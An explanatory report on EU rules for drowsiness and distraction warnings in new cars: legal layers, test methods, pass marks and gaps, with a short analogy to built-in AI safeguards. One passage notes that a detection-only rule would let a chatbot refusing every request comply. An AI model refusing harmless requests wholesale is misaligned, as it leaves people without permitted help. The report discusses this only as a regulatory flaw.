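# Lessons from mandatory driver-monitoring technology for requiring built-in AI safeguards

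## What the driver-monitoring rules require and where they came from

Driver-monitoring technology estimates whether a driver is awake and watching the road, usually from a camera facing the driver or from the way the driver steers. European Union law requires two forms of it. Since July 2024, every new vehicle registered in the EU has had to have a drowsiness warning, which alerts drivers who show signs of falling asleep. On 7 July 2026, it also became compulsory for every new vehicle to have a distraction warning, which alerts drivers who look away from the road for too long. Both rules apply to manufacturers and place no new duty on drivers.

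A driver who looks down at their lap for four seconds at 60 km/h travels about 67 metres. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets the technical rules for distraction warnings in newly registered cars. In ordinary conditions at this speed, the system must respond within 3.5 seconds with a light or message and a sound or vibration. In difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance, the system may wait up to 1.5 seconds longer, so a four-second look can pass without a warning. The system can also miss the look early in the trip, because it may take up to a minute of driving to calibrate.

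The warning may grow more intense until the driver looks up, but the rules do not require the car to brake or slow down. The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. The lap is one of the places a test driver must look when a new model is tested for approval.

Pointing a camera at the driver's face raises a privacy objection, which Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026) put in its headline. The law permits the camera but forbids the system to identify the driver. Data must stay inside the vehicle's closed loop, no third party may access them, and the system must delete them immediately after processing. These limits seem to have met the objection in Germany, where n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) found data-protection advocates content with the rule two weeks after it took effect. The complaints came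 from car testers, who found the beeping annoying.

### Three layers of law

The top-level rule is the General Safety Regulation (GSR), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which lists the safety systems a new vehicle must have to be sold in the EU. Article 6 requires seven systems in all motor vehicles, including heavy trucks and buses. These include drowsiness and distraction warnings, reversing detection and a crash data recorder.

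The GSR defines each warning in one sentence. A drowsiness warning "assesses the driver's alertness through vehicle systems analysis" and warns the driver if needed. A distraction warning helps the driver keep paying attention to traffic and warns "when he or she is distracted". These definitions are too vague for engineers to build to or for inspectors to fail a car on, because they don't specify how drowsy or distracted a driver must be to trigger a warning, or how often the system may be wrong.

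The legislators settled a few points in the GSR itself rather than leaving them to the Commission. The GSR limits the use of data and bars the two systems from prompting the driver separately and at the same time when a single action triggers both. It goes further for intelligent speed assistance, a related system that tells drivers when they are over the limit. Drivers must be able to switch that system off, it must come back on each time the vehicle starts, and its performance targets must keep errors low in real driving. The GSR has no such provisions for the two driver monitors, so the Commission had to settle these points.

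It did so in the second layer, the delegated regulations. These are technical rules that the Commission adopts under a power delegated by the Parliament and the Council, either of which can block a regulation by objecting within two months. The drowsiness rules, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341, began as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 23.4.2021* (2021) and tie the warning to a scale of sleepiness. The Commission adopted the distraction rules, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590, as its *Commission Delegated Regulation of 13.7.2023* (2023). They define distraction by where the driver looks and for how long.

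The third layer, type approval, enforces the other two. It is the official certification of a vehicle model before sale. A national approval authority grants it, relying on a testing body it designates, called a technical service, to check the manufacturer's evidence and run tests. A model that does not meet the GSR and its delegated regulations is not approved, so the manufacturer cannot lawfully put it on the market.

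This arrangement lets the Commission tighten a threshold without reopening the GSR. It also meant that the Parliament and the Council fixed the compliance dates in 2019, before anyone had written the tests. To protect manufacturers from the consequences, the GSR requires the Commission to publish each delegated regulation at least 15 months before the compliance dates it applies to. The Commission was late both times for the first of those dates, adopting the drowsiness rules a little over 14 months ahead and the distraction rules less than 12 months ahead.

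### The timetable and the reasons for it

| System | New types | All new vehicles | EU technical rules | UN counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 | 2021/1341 | Regulation 182 |
| Distraction warning | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 | 2023/2590 | Regulation 183 |

Each system has two dates, one for new models and one for new cars. From the first date, authorities refuse to approve any new model that lacks the system, but models already approved stay on sale. From the second date, authorities refuse to register any new vehicle without it, however old the design. The GSR gives the reason in general terms, as time for manufacturers to adapt. The two years between the dates let a company first build the system into models it is still designing, then either add it to older models or stop selling them. Neither date applies to cars already on the road, so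 the share of traffic with these warnings will rise only as fast as people replace their vehicles.

The European Commission has given technical reasons for the further two-year gap between the drowsiness and distraction requirements. *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), a Commission notice published the day after the last deadline, attributes the phasing to the extra time manufacturers needed for the more demanding features. The Commission was more candid in its 2023 distraction rules, where it cited the wide variety of drivers and seating positions and the "relative market immaturity of existing technologies", and set requirements it considered realistic and attainable.

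Because of that caution, the rule covers only long visual distraction. It does not cover a driver who repeatedly glances at a phone for two seconds at a time, or one who looks straight ahead while absorbed in a quarrel. The Commission has undertaken to adopt requirements for a next stage by July 2027, and its list of subjects includes intermittent distraction, cognitive distraction and technical means of avoiding distraction. The GSR also requires a general review of its safety systems by the same month, covering how widely they are in use, whether they work as intended and how convenient users find them. Convenience matters because a driver who finds the beeping intolerable can easily switch it off. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that such systems can save more lives if their design suits the people who use them.

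### The crash figures and the forecast

The case for the GSR was that road safety in the EU had stopped improving. According to its preamble, 25,300 people died on EU roads in 2017, a number that had not changed in four years, and about 135,000 people a year were seriously injured in collisions. These figures are now nine years old.

The share of this due to distraction is much less certain. The European Commission estimates that road users' distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe. It also cites American figures from 2009, in which driver distraction may contribute to 16% of fatal collisions and 22% of all collisions. It thinks these numbers are probably too low, because investigators struggle to establish after a crash what the driver was paying attention to. That is plausible, since daydreaming, unlike a phone call, leaves no record.

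But a range as wide as 10% to 30% is weak support for any precise claim about benefits. The estimate also covers a larger problem than the rule addresses, because "road users" includes more people than drivers, and drivers lose track of the road in ways other than looking down for several seconds. The range is best read as a generous upper limit on what a distraction warning could prevent.

When the GSR began to apply in July 2022, the Commission forecast that the new measures would save more than 25,000 lives and avoid at least 140,000 serious injuries by 2038. It made this forecast before most of the systems were common on the road. The forecast covers the entire package, so the 25,000 figure is not an estimate for driver monitoring alone. The package also includes emergency braking and lane-keeping, which act on the car directly and do not depend on the driver responding to a warning.

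### From EU rule to UN regulation

Other countries are adopting the European text with few changes to its principles. They are doing so through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on common technical rules for vehicles under a 1958 treaty. A country that applies one of these UN regulations recognises approvals granted under it by other participating countries, so manufacturers do not have to test the same car several times.

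Australia's representative started the work on distraction in November 2023 by proposing that the Forum's general-safety group take up the subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rulemaking. An Australian draft followed in July 2025, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced driver distraction warning systems* (2025). On 5 March 2026, the EU's member governments committed the Union to vote for the proposals on distraction and drowsiness. Their decision, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026), notes that the UN regulations will bind the Union. The Forum passed both regulations at its session later that month, each by 35 votes to none with no abstentions. GlobalAutoRegs records the votes in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) for UN Regulation 183 on distraction and in *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW)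 System* (2026) for UN Regulation 182 on drowsiness. Both build on the EU's delegated regulations.

Regulations 182 and 183 will probably take effect on 20 October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026), a status note dated 25 June 2026, gives that as the expected date for "the four new UN Regulations", but it counts five new regulations from the March session and does not name the four.

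A unanimous vote also does not commit governments to requiring the system. Under the treaty clause that the United Nations (2026) quotes in a notice about a later regulation, a new UN regulation enters into force only for countries that have not declared that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it. A country can also recognise another country's approvals without obliging every manufacturer to fit the system, since national or EU law determines that obligation.

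The United States is not a party to the 1958 treaty, but Carscoops predicted that America would be next, and a federal statute gives that prediction some support. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress directed the Department of Transportation to write a standard for technology that detects impaired drivers and can prevent or limit the operation of the car. This mandate targets alcohol and other impairment more than phone use, and it requires a stronger response than either European system provides.

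### Warnings, lockouts and the two kinds of error

The European driver monitors give warnings, which leave the driver free to carry on, while the American statute describes a lockout, which prevents or limits use of the vehicle. The GSR goes some way towards a lockout for alcohol by requiring manufacturers to fit every new vehicle with a standard interface for an alcohol interlock, a device that keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. It does not require anyone to attach the interlock itself.

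Warnings and lockouts both depend on detection, which can fail in two ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system doesn't respond to a real case. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning or block when the condition the system is meant to detect is absent, such as a beep at a driver who is checking a mirror. If drivers in a trial look at their laps for too long on 100 occasions and the system responds to 90 of them, it has missed ten. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 90%.

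With a given sensor and software, a manufacturer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A system that waits for a longer look away from the road before it responds will bother fewer attentive drivers but also catch fewer distracted ones. The extra 1.5 seconds that the distraction rules allow in difficult conditions have this effect.

The same terms apply to a built-in AI safeguard, a protective function that the maker of an AI product must include in it, in contrast to a rule addressed to the user. A chatbot might have to recognise that a user is in a mental-health crisis and show a helpline number, which is a warning, or refuse a request for help with making a weapon, which is a lockout on that request. A false alarm that leads it to reject a harmless request is called a false refusal. The legal obligation has the same form for cars and AI, since a company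 must ship software that estimates a person's state or conduct and acts on the estimate while it is still uncertain. The European Commission acknowledged that the distraction warning "must interpret human behaviour which always has a level of uncertainty", and for that reason it lets testers repeat a test with a variation of the distracted behaviour. The behaviour is harder to define for AI, because a dangerous request can take any wording, whereas a driver's lap is in much the same place in every car. An AI law would still need what the car rules already contain, which is a definition of the behaviour to detect, a test for it and a date after which a product without the safeguard cannot be sold.

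## How the drowsiness rule turns a feeling into a test

Drowsiness is harder to stage in a test than distraction, because a driver can look at their lap on cue but can't become drowsy at will. Crash records are as poor a guide to drowsiness as to distraction. The European Commission considers fatigue a factor in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. In *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for the national vehicle standards agency, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) report that police in Britain recorded fatigue in only 3.3% of fatal collisions, a figure they think is almost certainly too low.

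A legal test for drowsiness detection therefore needs an independent way to decide who is drowsy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) normally relies on drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness in a trial run by the manufacturer. The system passes if it warns enough of the drivers who say they are sleepy, and it can pass while missing more than half of the drowsy episodes.

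### What the car measures

The system has to infer drowsiness from the way the car moves. The regulation gives two signs as examples. One is that the driver makes fewer of the tiny steering corrections that keep a car straight and more large, fast ones. The other is that the car's position within its lane varies more. Manufacturers may use another measure of driving performance if it is accurate and robust, and they may add supporting evidence, such as the driver's physiology.

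Detecting drowsiness from steering is the cheap option. Deans and colleagues explain that cars already have a steering-angle sensor for electronic stability control, so a manufacturer may need little more than software. Other systems add a camera. *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning Systems* (Balasubrahmanyan and Akbar Badusha, 2026) describes one that learns an eye-opening threshold for each driver and tracks how much of the time the driver's eyes are closed.

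The system must switch itself on above 70 km/h, begin monitoring within five minutes and work normally between 65 and 130 km/h. It only has to be effective on multi-lane roads with visible markings on both sides of the lane, in weather that does not limit its operation. Vehicles designed for a top speed of 70 km/h or less are exempt. The Commission reasoned that fatigue mostly sets in on long drives at constant speed, and that steering in towns changes too much for the available technology to interpret. The mandate therefore does not protect a nurse who drives home across a city at 50 km/h after a night shift.

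### The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale

The regulation measures drowsiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Level 7 is "sleepy, no effort to keep awake" and level 8 is "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The system must warn at level 8 or above and may warn at level 7.

The scale came out of field studies of paper-mill workers and train drivers. In *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, one of its developers recalls wanting a simple rating directly linked to physical signs of sleepiness. The team first tested people at four in the morning who had not slept. When participants missed a signal in a visual attention test, their eyes tended to roll slowly and their brain activity changed in characteristic ways. In a later experiment, participants rated themselves on a prototype of the scale while the researchers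 recorded their brain activity. The top of the scale was meant to describe an overpowering sleepiness that anyone would recognise.

Self-ratings of drowsiness track objective measures loosely. The review *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* describes a study in which 16 women rated their drowsiness eight times a day for three days. Higher ratings went with slower reactions, more lapses and changes in brain activity. The correlation was 0.56, so one measure accounts for a little under a third of the variation in the other. That is good enough to compare groups of tired and rested people, but the regulation uses the scale to decide whether one driver was drowsy at one moment.

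### Why the manufacturer runs a trial on people

The European Commission concluded that neither a fixed set of tests nor a programmable machine could fully test these systems, because they infer a physical state from indirect signs. A robot could steer the way engineers think a drowsy person steers, but that would only show that the system recognises the engineers' idea of drowsiness. The Commission also had no existing test to adopt. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, had no protocol for drowsiness warnings when the Commission wrote the rule. *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) systems* (2021), published by TRL, a British research company that helped to set the minimum performance, describes regulating systems that monitor and predict driver behaviour as something nobody had done before.

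The manufacturer tests the system on people and submits the results, which the technical service checks. The test needs at least ten participants who resemble the vehicle's intended drivers and did not help develop the system. They can drive in a simulator or on a real road, but a road trial needs a safety backup, such as a second driver with a duplicate set of pedals.

The manufacturer trains the participants to use the scale, then asks for a rating about every five minutes once they report at least some signs of sleepiness. The regulation recommends muting the warnings because a beep could wake the driver and change the next rating. The trial therefore measures only detection, not whether the warning makes a sleepy driver stop.

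The table shows how the manufacturer scores each combination of rating and response.

| Driver's rating | System warns | System stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | False alarm | Correct |
| 7 | Detection | Not a miss |
| 8 or 9 | Detection | Miss, unless the next rating is 7 or lower |

A warning counts as a detection if the driver's drowsiness rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher, and that run of the test then ends. The manufacturer records a miss only if the rating rises from below 8 to 8 or 9 with no warning and, if the test continues, the next rating is also 8 or 9. If the next rating is 7, the manufacturer counts the lack of a warning as correct and documents the episode as an outlier. If it is below 7, the manufacturer discards the data from that run, because the driver's ratings are probably unreliable.

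These rules keep a participant's single mistaken rating from counting against the system. They also favour the system, because it gets credit for warning at level 7 but isn't penalised for failing to warn at that level.

### The pass mark

For each driver, the manufacturer calculates:

sensitivity = detections ÷ (detections + misses) × 100%

It then averages the drivers' results, giving each driver the same weight however many episodes they had. The system passes if this average is above 40% or a lower bound on the results is above 20%.

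The manufacturer finds the lower bound by subtracting a margin from the average. In the Council of the European Union's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2021), which reproduces the April 2021 text, the margin is 1.645 times a measure of how much the participants' results vary. The Commission replaced this equation in August 2021 through the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.4.2021* (2021), but left the accompanying explanation unchanged.

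That explanation treats two different quantities as one. It defines the bound as the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, which ordinarily expresses uncertainty about an average and narrows as more people take part. It also includes the claim that 95% of participants will have a sensitivity above 20%. That share depends on how much drivers differ from one another, which testing more of them does not change.

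Both thresholds depend on the conditions of the trial. They fall to 35% and 17.5% for a test on an open road, and rise to 45% and 22.5% if the participants' drowsiness is assessed at intervals of more than 15 minutes. The regulation's introductory line assigns the reduction to simulated tests, but the clause and the worked figures beside it show that it applies to open-road tests.

Suppose that ten invented drivers use a simulator and each has five drowsy episodes, in separate runs.

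| Drivers | Detected, each | Missed, each | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| C, D and E | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| F and G | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| H, I and J | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The average is 42%, so the system passes, even though it missed 29 of the 50 episodes and never warned three of the ten drivers.

A rule that actually required 95% of drivers to be above 20% would reject this system because of drivers H, I and J. The system would pass under a rule that used an ordinary confidence interval for the average, which has a lower bound of about 25%. In the preamble, the Commission says manufacturers should preferably use the lower-bound criterion because it ensures that the system works equally well for all drivers. But meeting either criterion is enough, so a manufacturer whose system fails completely for some drivers can rely on the average.

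The scoring of level 7 can inflate a system's result even more. The results include only participants with at least one detection or miss, and the manufacturer may draw them from a larger trial. So a driver who never gets past level 7 scores 100% if the system warns them and is left out of the results if it doesn't. Suppose 25 people do one run each. Five reach level 8 and get no warning. The other 20 stop at level 7, and five of them get a warning. The results then cover ten people, half at 100% and half at zero, for an average of 50%. The technical service might well query such a file, but the system would have met the numerical criterion after warning only five of the 25 drivers, none of whom reached level 8.

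### False alarms do not count

The regulation defines false positives but does not count them in the sensitivity formula or in either acceptance criterion. A system that warned constantly on the motorway would therefore score 100% for sensitivity, because it would catch every drowsy episode.

In *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025) rebuilt three published methods that classify a driver's state from signals such as steering and lane position. One method used a button-pressing task as a stand-in for drowsiness, and in one set-up it labelled practically every sample as positive. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, meaning it caught every positive sample. Its accuracy was 76%, but only because about 76% of the samples were positive. On a standard measure of how well it told positive samples from negative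 ones, it did no better than chance.

The regulation restricts over-sensitive systems only through general duties. The manufacturer must design the system "to avoid or minimise the system error rate" in real driving, and its trial must show that the monitoring is accurate, robust and scientifically valid. Neither duty sets a numerical limit, so an authority that wanted to reject an over-sensitive system would have to argue about what counts as minimal. Manufacturers do have a commercial reason to avoid annoying customers, and some Subaru owners surveyed in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) already thought some of their alerts were false.

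Deans and colleagues recommend a standard evaluation that reports false alarms as well as sensitivity. Leaving out false alarms would be worse in a law on AI safeguards. If the law set only a minimum detection rate for dangerous requests, a chatbot that refused every request would comply.

### Whether drivers can judge their own sleepiness

The sharpest criticism of the Karolinska scale comes from Optalert, a company promoting its own alternative, a score based on blinks and eyelid movements. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that the scale measures how tired people feel, while the system is meant to detect impaired driving. A participant may feel very sleepy and drive well, or feel fine and drive badly. Asking for a rating also rouses the participant, which reduces the drowsiness under study. Optalert's *Direct Mapping to the KSS* presents the company's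 score as a way to comply with the regulation.

At least one of the company's supporting claims is wrong. The company says Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol requires earlier detection than the regulation does, and quotes the protocol as requiring it at "a KSS level >7 at the latest". But KSS levels are whole numbers, so the first level above 7 is 8, which is also the regulation's threshold.

The central objection is still a good one, and the modest correlation with objective measures supports it. A driver at level 8 is by definition aware of struggling to stay awake, so a system gets credit in the trial mostly for telling people what they already know. A driver who is impaired without feeling sleepy would benefit more from a warning, but gives a low rating, so a warning is scored as a false alarm and silence as correct.

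Optalert would instead keep participants awake for 34 hours, put them on a test track with a safety driver and record when they drift out of their lane. The system would have to warn them before they left the lane a second time within 15 minutes. This test measures something closer to what causes crashes, but it is expensive and has its own bias. Optalert says driving usually gets measurably worse only after 24 hours awake, so a system designed to pass might do little for someone who is nodding off after a long but ordinary day.

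The regulation also allows a manufacturer to measure drowsiness with brain recordings, the percentage of time the eyes are closed, or independent ratings of driver video by at least three sleep experts. Expert ratings avoid waking the participant with a question. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* cites evidence that observers' ratings of drivers' faces correlate with brain activity, driving performance and the Karolinska scale. Japan's transport ministry has included criteria for such ratings in its guidelines. In the EU, however, the manufacturer must still show that its chosen threshold is equivalent to level 8 on the Karolinska scale.

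### The case for an attainable minimum

The Commission deliberately set a low pass mark. As in the distraction rules, it cited immature technology and required only what was attainable. It also set the mark low because the measurement was indirect and drowsiness affects people in different ways. The Commission wanted a technology-neutral rule to encourage new approaches, and a pass mark that only the best cameras could reach might have excluded systems that rely on steering.

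Independent evidence suggests that the Commission was right to be cautious. Nakagama and colleagues list 14 earlier studies of detecting drowsiness from vehicle movement, with reported results between 74% and 98%. They rebuilt three methods and tested them on a public dataset from 82 people in a driving simulator, using brain activity as the reference. Under the same test conditions, one method's accuracy fell from the published 98% to 65% and another's from 91% to 70%. The third had a published "correct rate" of 95% but reached only 51%. The researchers suspect that some of the original studies trained the software on the same data they later used to test it. The researchers could get close to the 98% result only by doing this themselves.

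The researchers' own simpler method reached 88% accuracy, the best result in the comparison. This figure is not comparable with the regulation's 40% sensitivity, because accuracy also counts correct answers about alert drivers. The researchers labelled the lowest 60% of drowsiness readings as awake and the highest 22.2% as drowsy. In a test set with those proportions, software that classified every reading as awake would be right 73% of the time. The result also comes from participants with an average age of 20 who drove for about 25 minutes on a straight simulated highway.

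The result also exposes a gap in the EU trial. The regulation excludes the system's developers from the minimum ten participants, but it does not explicitly require manufacturers to validate the system on recordings other than those they used to tune it.

Another reason to set an attainable minimum was that the compliance dates were already fixed, so a pass mark no system could reach would have kept new models off the market from July 2022. A warning that detects two drowsy episodes in five can still prevent some crashes if it rarely goes off without cause and drivers do not come to rely on it, but the drowsiness trial does not check either condition.

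The argument that the technology is too immature also gets weaker as the technology improves. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that camera-based systems had improved a lot in the previous two to three years, partly because of regulation. Suppliers have an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot easily check. The review found no published accuracy evaluations based on a standard test for any system on the market, so a buyer learns only that a car passed. Publishing each system's score would have given manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum without making it harder to meet.

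Governments are now revising the UN counterpart, Regulation 182. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* lists a paper on opportunities for improvement that Australia presented in October 2025, five months before the Forum adopted the first version. The working group plans to submit the revision in October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG*. Unless the EU acts sooner, its 2021 pass mark will probably still apply then.

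## How the distraction rule defines looking away

The drowsiness rules are meant to measure how a driver feels, which is difficult. The distraction rules, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590, measure only where the driver looks, for how long and how fast the car is going. In a memorandum on what the regulation means for Northern Ireland, the UK's Department for Transport (2023) wrote that these systems alert drivers "deemed to have become distracted". The word "deemed" is apt because a driver whose eyes rest on the lower part of the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h counts as distracted, whatever they are thinking about. The rules don't count a driver as distracted for planning dinner while staring at the road.

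### Three areas measured from the driver's eyes

Every angle in the regulation starts from one imaginary eye point. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) place it 635 mm above a reference mark that the manufacturer sets for the driver's seat when designing the vehicle. For buses and larger trucks that do not share a passenger car's platform, manufacturers can instead use a point 1,163 mm above and 678 mm behind the driver's heel at the accelerator. The Commission divides the cabin into three areas as seen from the eye point.

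| Area | Where it is | What it usually contains | Must a long look trigger a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roof, and anything more than 55° to the left or right of straight ahead | The rear seats | No |
| 2 | The windscreen and windows, with a 10° margin around them | The road and the mirrors | No |
| 3 | Anything below a plane that slopes down at 30° from the eye point, except what areas 1 and 2 already cover | The driver's lap and the footwell | Yes |

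Manufacturers can choose to extend area 3 into the other two areas. The European Commission defines area 1 as the "overlap" of the roof and the side zones. Taken literally, that would cover only the outer parts of the roof. The Commission almost certainly meant the roof and side zones combined, since it deferred rules on looking to the rear to the next stage.

The regulation also sets no limit on how long a driver may look into the gap between areas 2 and 3. If the bottom edge of the windscreen is 5° below the driver's eye level, area 2 ends at 15° down and area 3 begins at 30°. On a dashboard 70 cm in front of the eyes, the gap runs from about 19 cm to 40 cm below eye level, a likely place for an instrument panel, a touchscreen or a phone in a holder.

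The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, complained in a letter to the Commission that the January 2023 draft covered little more than looks at the laps and feet of the people in front (ETSC, 2023). The draft left out long looks at the dashboard, the touchscreen and phones at that height. The adopted rules include the instrument panel and the infotainment display in the approval test, but a missing warning counts against the system only if the driver is looking at a spot inside area 3. A carmaker therefore has to detect long looks at a low touchscreen but may not have to detect them at a high one. This has some logic, because a high screen keeps the road at the edge of the driver's vision, but a driver who reads messages there for ten seconds is still not watching the traffic.

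### Seconds, speeds and distances

The time limit for looks into area 3 is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and 6 seconds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. The allowance for difficult conditions raises these limits to 5 and 7.5 seconds. Those conditions can relate to the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings. The Commission capped the extra time but not the number of situations in which a manufacturer can claim it.

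The distance in metres that a car travels before the alert is its speed in km/h divided by 3.6, multiplied by the number of seconds until the alert. The table shows an example of a driver travelling at 60 km/h who looks down at a phone in their lap.

| Time since the eyes dropped | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | The look enters area 3 and the clock starts |
| 2 seconds | 33 m | Nothing yet |
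| 3.5 seconds | 58 m | Latest alert in ordinary conditions |
| 4 seconds | 67 m | Latest alert that passes the approval test, which allows half a second for measurement error |
| 5 seconds | 83 m | Latest alert in declared difficult conditions |

The driver then has to look up, take in the road and brake. If that takes one more second, the car will have travelled 75 metres in ordinary conditions before it begins to slow down.

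ETSC would have preferred an alert much closer to two seconds. It cited a 2012 study by Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan that linked glances of more than two seconds away from the windscreen to a doubling of collision risk, which suggests that much of the danger has already arisen by the time the system has to respond. But an alert at two seconds would interrupt many more drivers, including some who are only adjusting the heating, so the limit can't be set from the evidence on risk alone.

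The limit is harder to defend at lower speeds. A car at 40 km/h covers 40 ÷ 3.6 × 6 = 67 metres before the alert, compared with 58 metres at 60 km/h. The difference is greatest around the threshold, where a car can travel 82 metres at 49 km/h but only 49 metres at 50 km/h. ETSC called the longer limit incomprehensible because speeds between 20 and 50 km/h are typical of towns, where drivers share the road with pedestrians and cyclists.

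The preamble to the regulation gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a car at 40 km/h has less than half the energy of the same car at 60 km/h and stops in a shorter distance. But a shorter stopping distance only helps a driver who is looking, and 67 metres of a town street can easily include a pedestrian crossing.

The timer runs whenever the system is active, at any speed. If a driver looks down for four seconds at 45 km/h and then reaches 50 km/h without looking up, the shorter limit has already passed and the alert is due immediately.

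A quick jump of the eyes or a glitch in the image could interrupt the count, so the Commission requires the system to ignore very short departures from area 3. The manufacturer sets the limit for these departures, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. If the limit is close to that minimum, a driver could read a phone for three seconds, look up for half a second and go back to reading, and the count could restart each time. At 60 km/h, this driver would travel 50 metres during each look at the phone, spend 51 seconds of every minute looking down and never get an alert. A longer limit would catch this pattern, but it would also cause needless alerts for drivers who had properly checked the road between two looks at the controls.

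The system may also suspend itself while an assisted-driving function is controlling the steering and speed, as long as that function has its own "appropriate driver monitoring system". It may hold back an alert while another system is warning of imminent danger, so the driver doesn't get two alarms at once.

### The alert and the covered camera

The system must show a warning light on the dashboard, but a driver looking into their lap is unlikely to see it. For the time limit, the alert counts as starting only when a sound or vibration begins. Most of the sound must lie between 200 and 8,000 hertz and between 50 and 90 decibels, and the manufacturer may adjust the volume to the noise in the cabin. The vibration can come through any part of the car likely to bring the driver's attention back to the road, such as the seat or the steering wheel.

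The Commission also requires the system to detect when something covers the sensor for more than a moment and to show a constant failure light. At a minimum, it must do this when no light reaches the sensor. Opaque tape over the lens should therefore trigger the light, but a film that blurs the image while letting light through might not. The rules do not require a warning sound, and they allow the car to keep driving normally.

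The requirement is weaker when the system loses the driver's face only temporarily, for instance because of a scarf. In that case, the failure light is optional, and the manufacturer may explain the limitation in writing instead of on the dashboard. A driver who has not read the manual may assume the system is working when it is not.

### Looking and paying attention

The GSR's distraction warning concerns the driver's attention to traffic, but the delegated regulation uses the direction of the driver's gaze as a substitute. This works well for someone typing a message in their lap but fails for a driver who is lost in thought. It can also fail for a driver who holds a phone against the top of the steering wheel, where the phone may fall within the 10° margin around the windscreen, and for a parent who turns round to a crying child.

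ETSC deeply regretted that the distraction rule omitted drivers who turn towards the back, a movement some suppliers had described as rather easy to detect. Suppliers had also told ETSC that the draft reflected technology from years earlier. These suppliers had a commercial interest in a stricter rule, because it would oblige carmakers to buy better systems. ETSC asked for a revision by 2025, two years before the Commission's deadline for the next stage.

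The substitute can also err in the other direction. Looking at a low speedometer and looking at a phone just beside it involve nearly the same angles. The time limit is mainly what distinguishes them, because reading a speed takes far less than 3.5 seconds. It works less well when a driver searches a touchscreen menu for the seat heating. *Was die neue Kamera-Pflicht im Auto für uns bedeutet*, an article by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reported the complaint that carmakers fit ever larger touchscreens, which force drivers to look away, and then a warning system that beeps at them for doing so.

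Mirror checks should not start the legal timer, since the mirrors normally lie within area 2. A system could still count one as distraction if its gaze estimate is off by a few degrees, or if the manufacturer has chosen to warn about more than the law requires.

Some manufacturers seem to have done so. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, testers got continuous beeping after briefly looking at the landscape, searching for a song on the touchscreen or glancing back at the children. The landscape is outside the window, in area 2, and the children are probably in area 1, so the regulation requires no warning for either. If the testers described those two incidents accurately, the manufacturers' calibration or a system error caused the beeping, and a more lenient EU limit would not have prevented it.

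Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show whether the warnings prevent crashes. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told dpa that field studies have shown that the warnings improve where drivers look. Researchers have not yet shown that the warnings lower the risk of crashing in real traffic.

### A fixed limit or a detection rate

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that anyone can check whether a system meets it. A tester looks at the gear lever, starts a stopwatch and waits for the beep. If there is no beep, the tester can repeat the look while the manufacturer watches. The approval test also doesn't average results, so a system that repeatedly misses looks at one required spot fails even if it responds everywhere else.

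Nobody can check a drowsiness warning this way, because the authority relies on the manufacturer's own trial. That trial is meant to measure, if only roughly, the state that makes driving dangerous, whereas the distraction limit precisely measures something less important. The approval test needs only one driver, so a pass is little evidence of how well the system works with other faces. Manufacturers must also supply evidence from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers, but the Commission set no detection rate for those tests.

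The Commission could have combined the two methods by keeping the 3.5-second limit and requiring systems to meet it in, say, nine looks out of ten across several dozen drivers of different heights and ages, with and without glasses. This would have made testing more expensive, though manufacturers already have to collect some evidence of this kind.

A fixed limit also gives manufacturers little reason to build systems that respond sooner than required. A system that responds after two seconds gets no more credit at approval than one that responds after 3.5 seconds, and owners may find the faster one more annoying. The drowsiness rules have the same weakness because they set a single pass mark.

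### What the system may record

The regulation requires the system to follow the driver's gaze by day and by night. It does not explicitly require a camera, but in practice carmakers use an infrared one aimed at the face.

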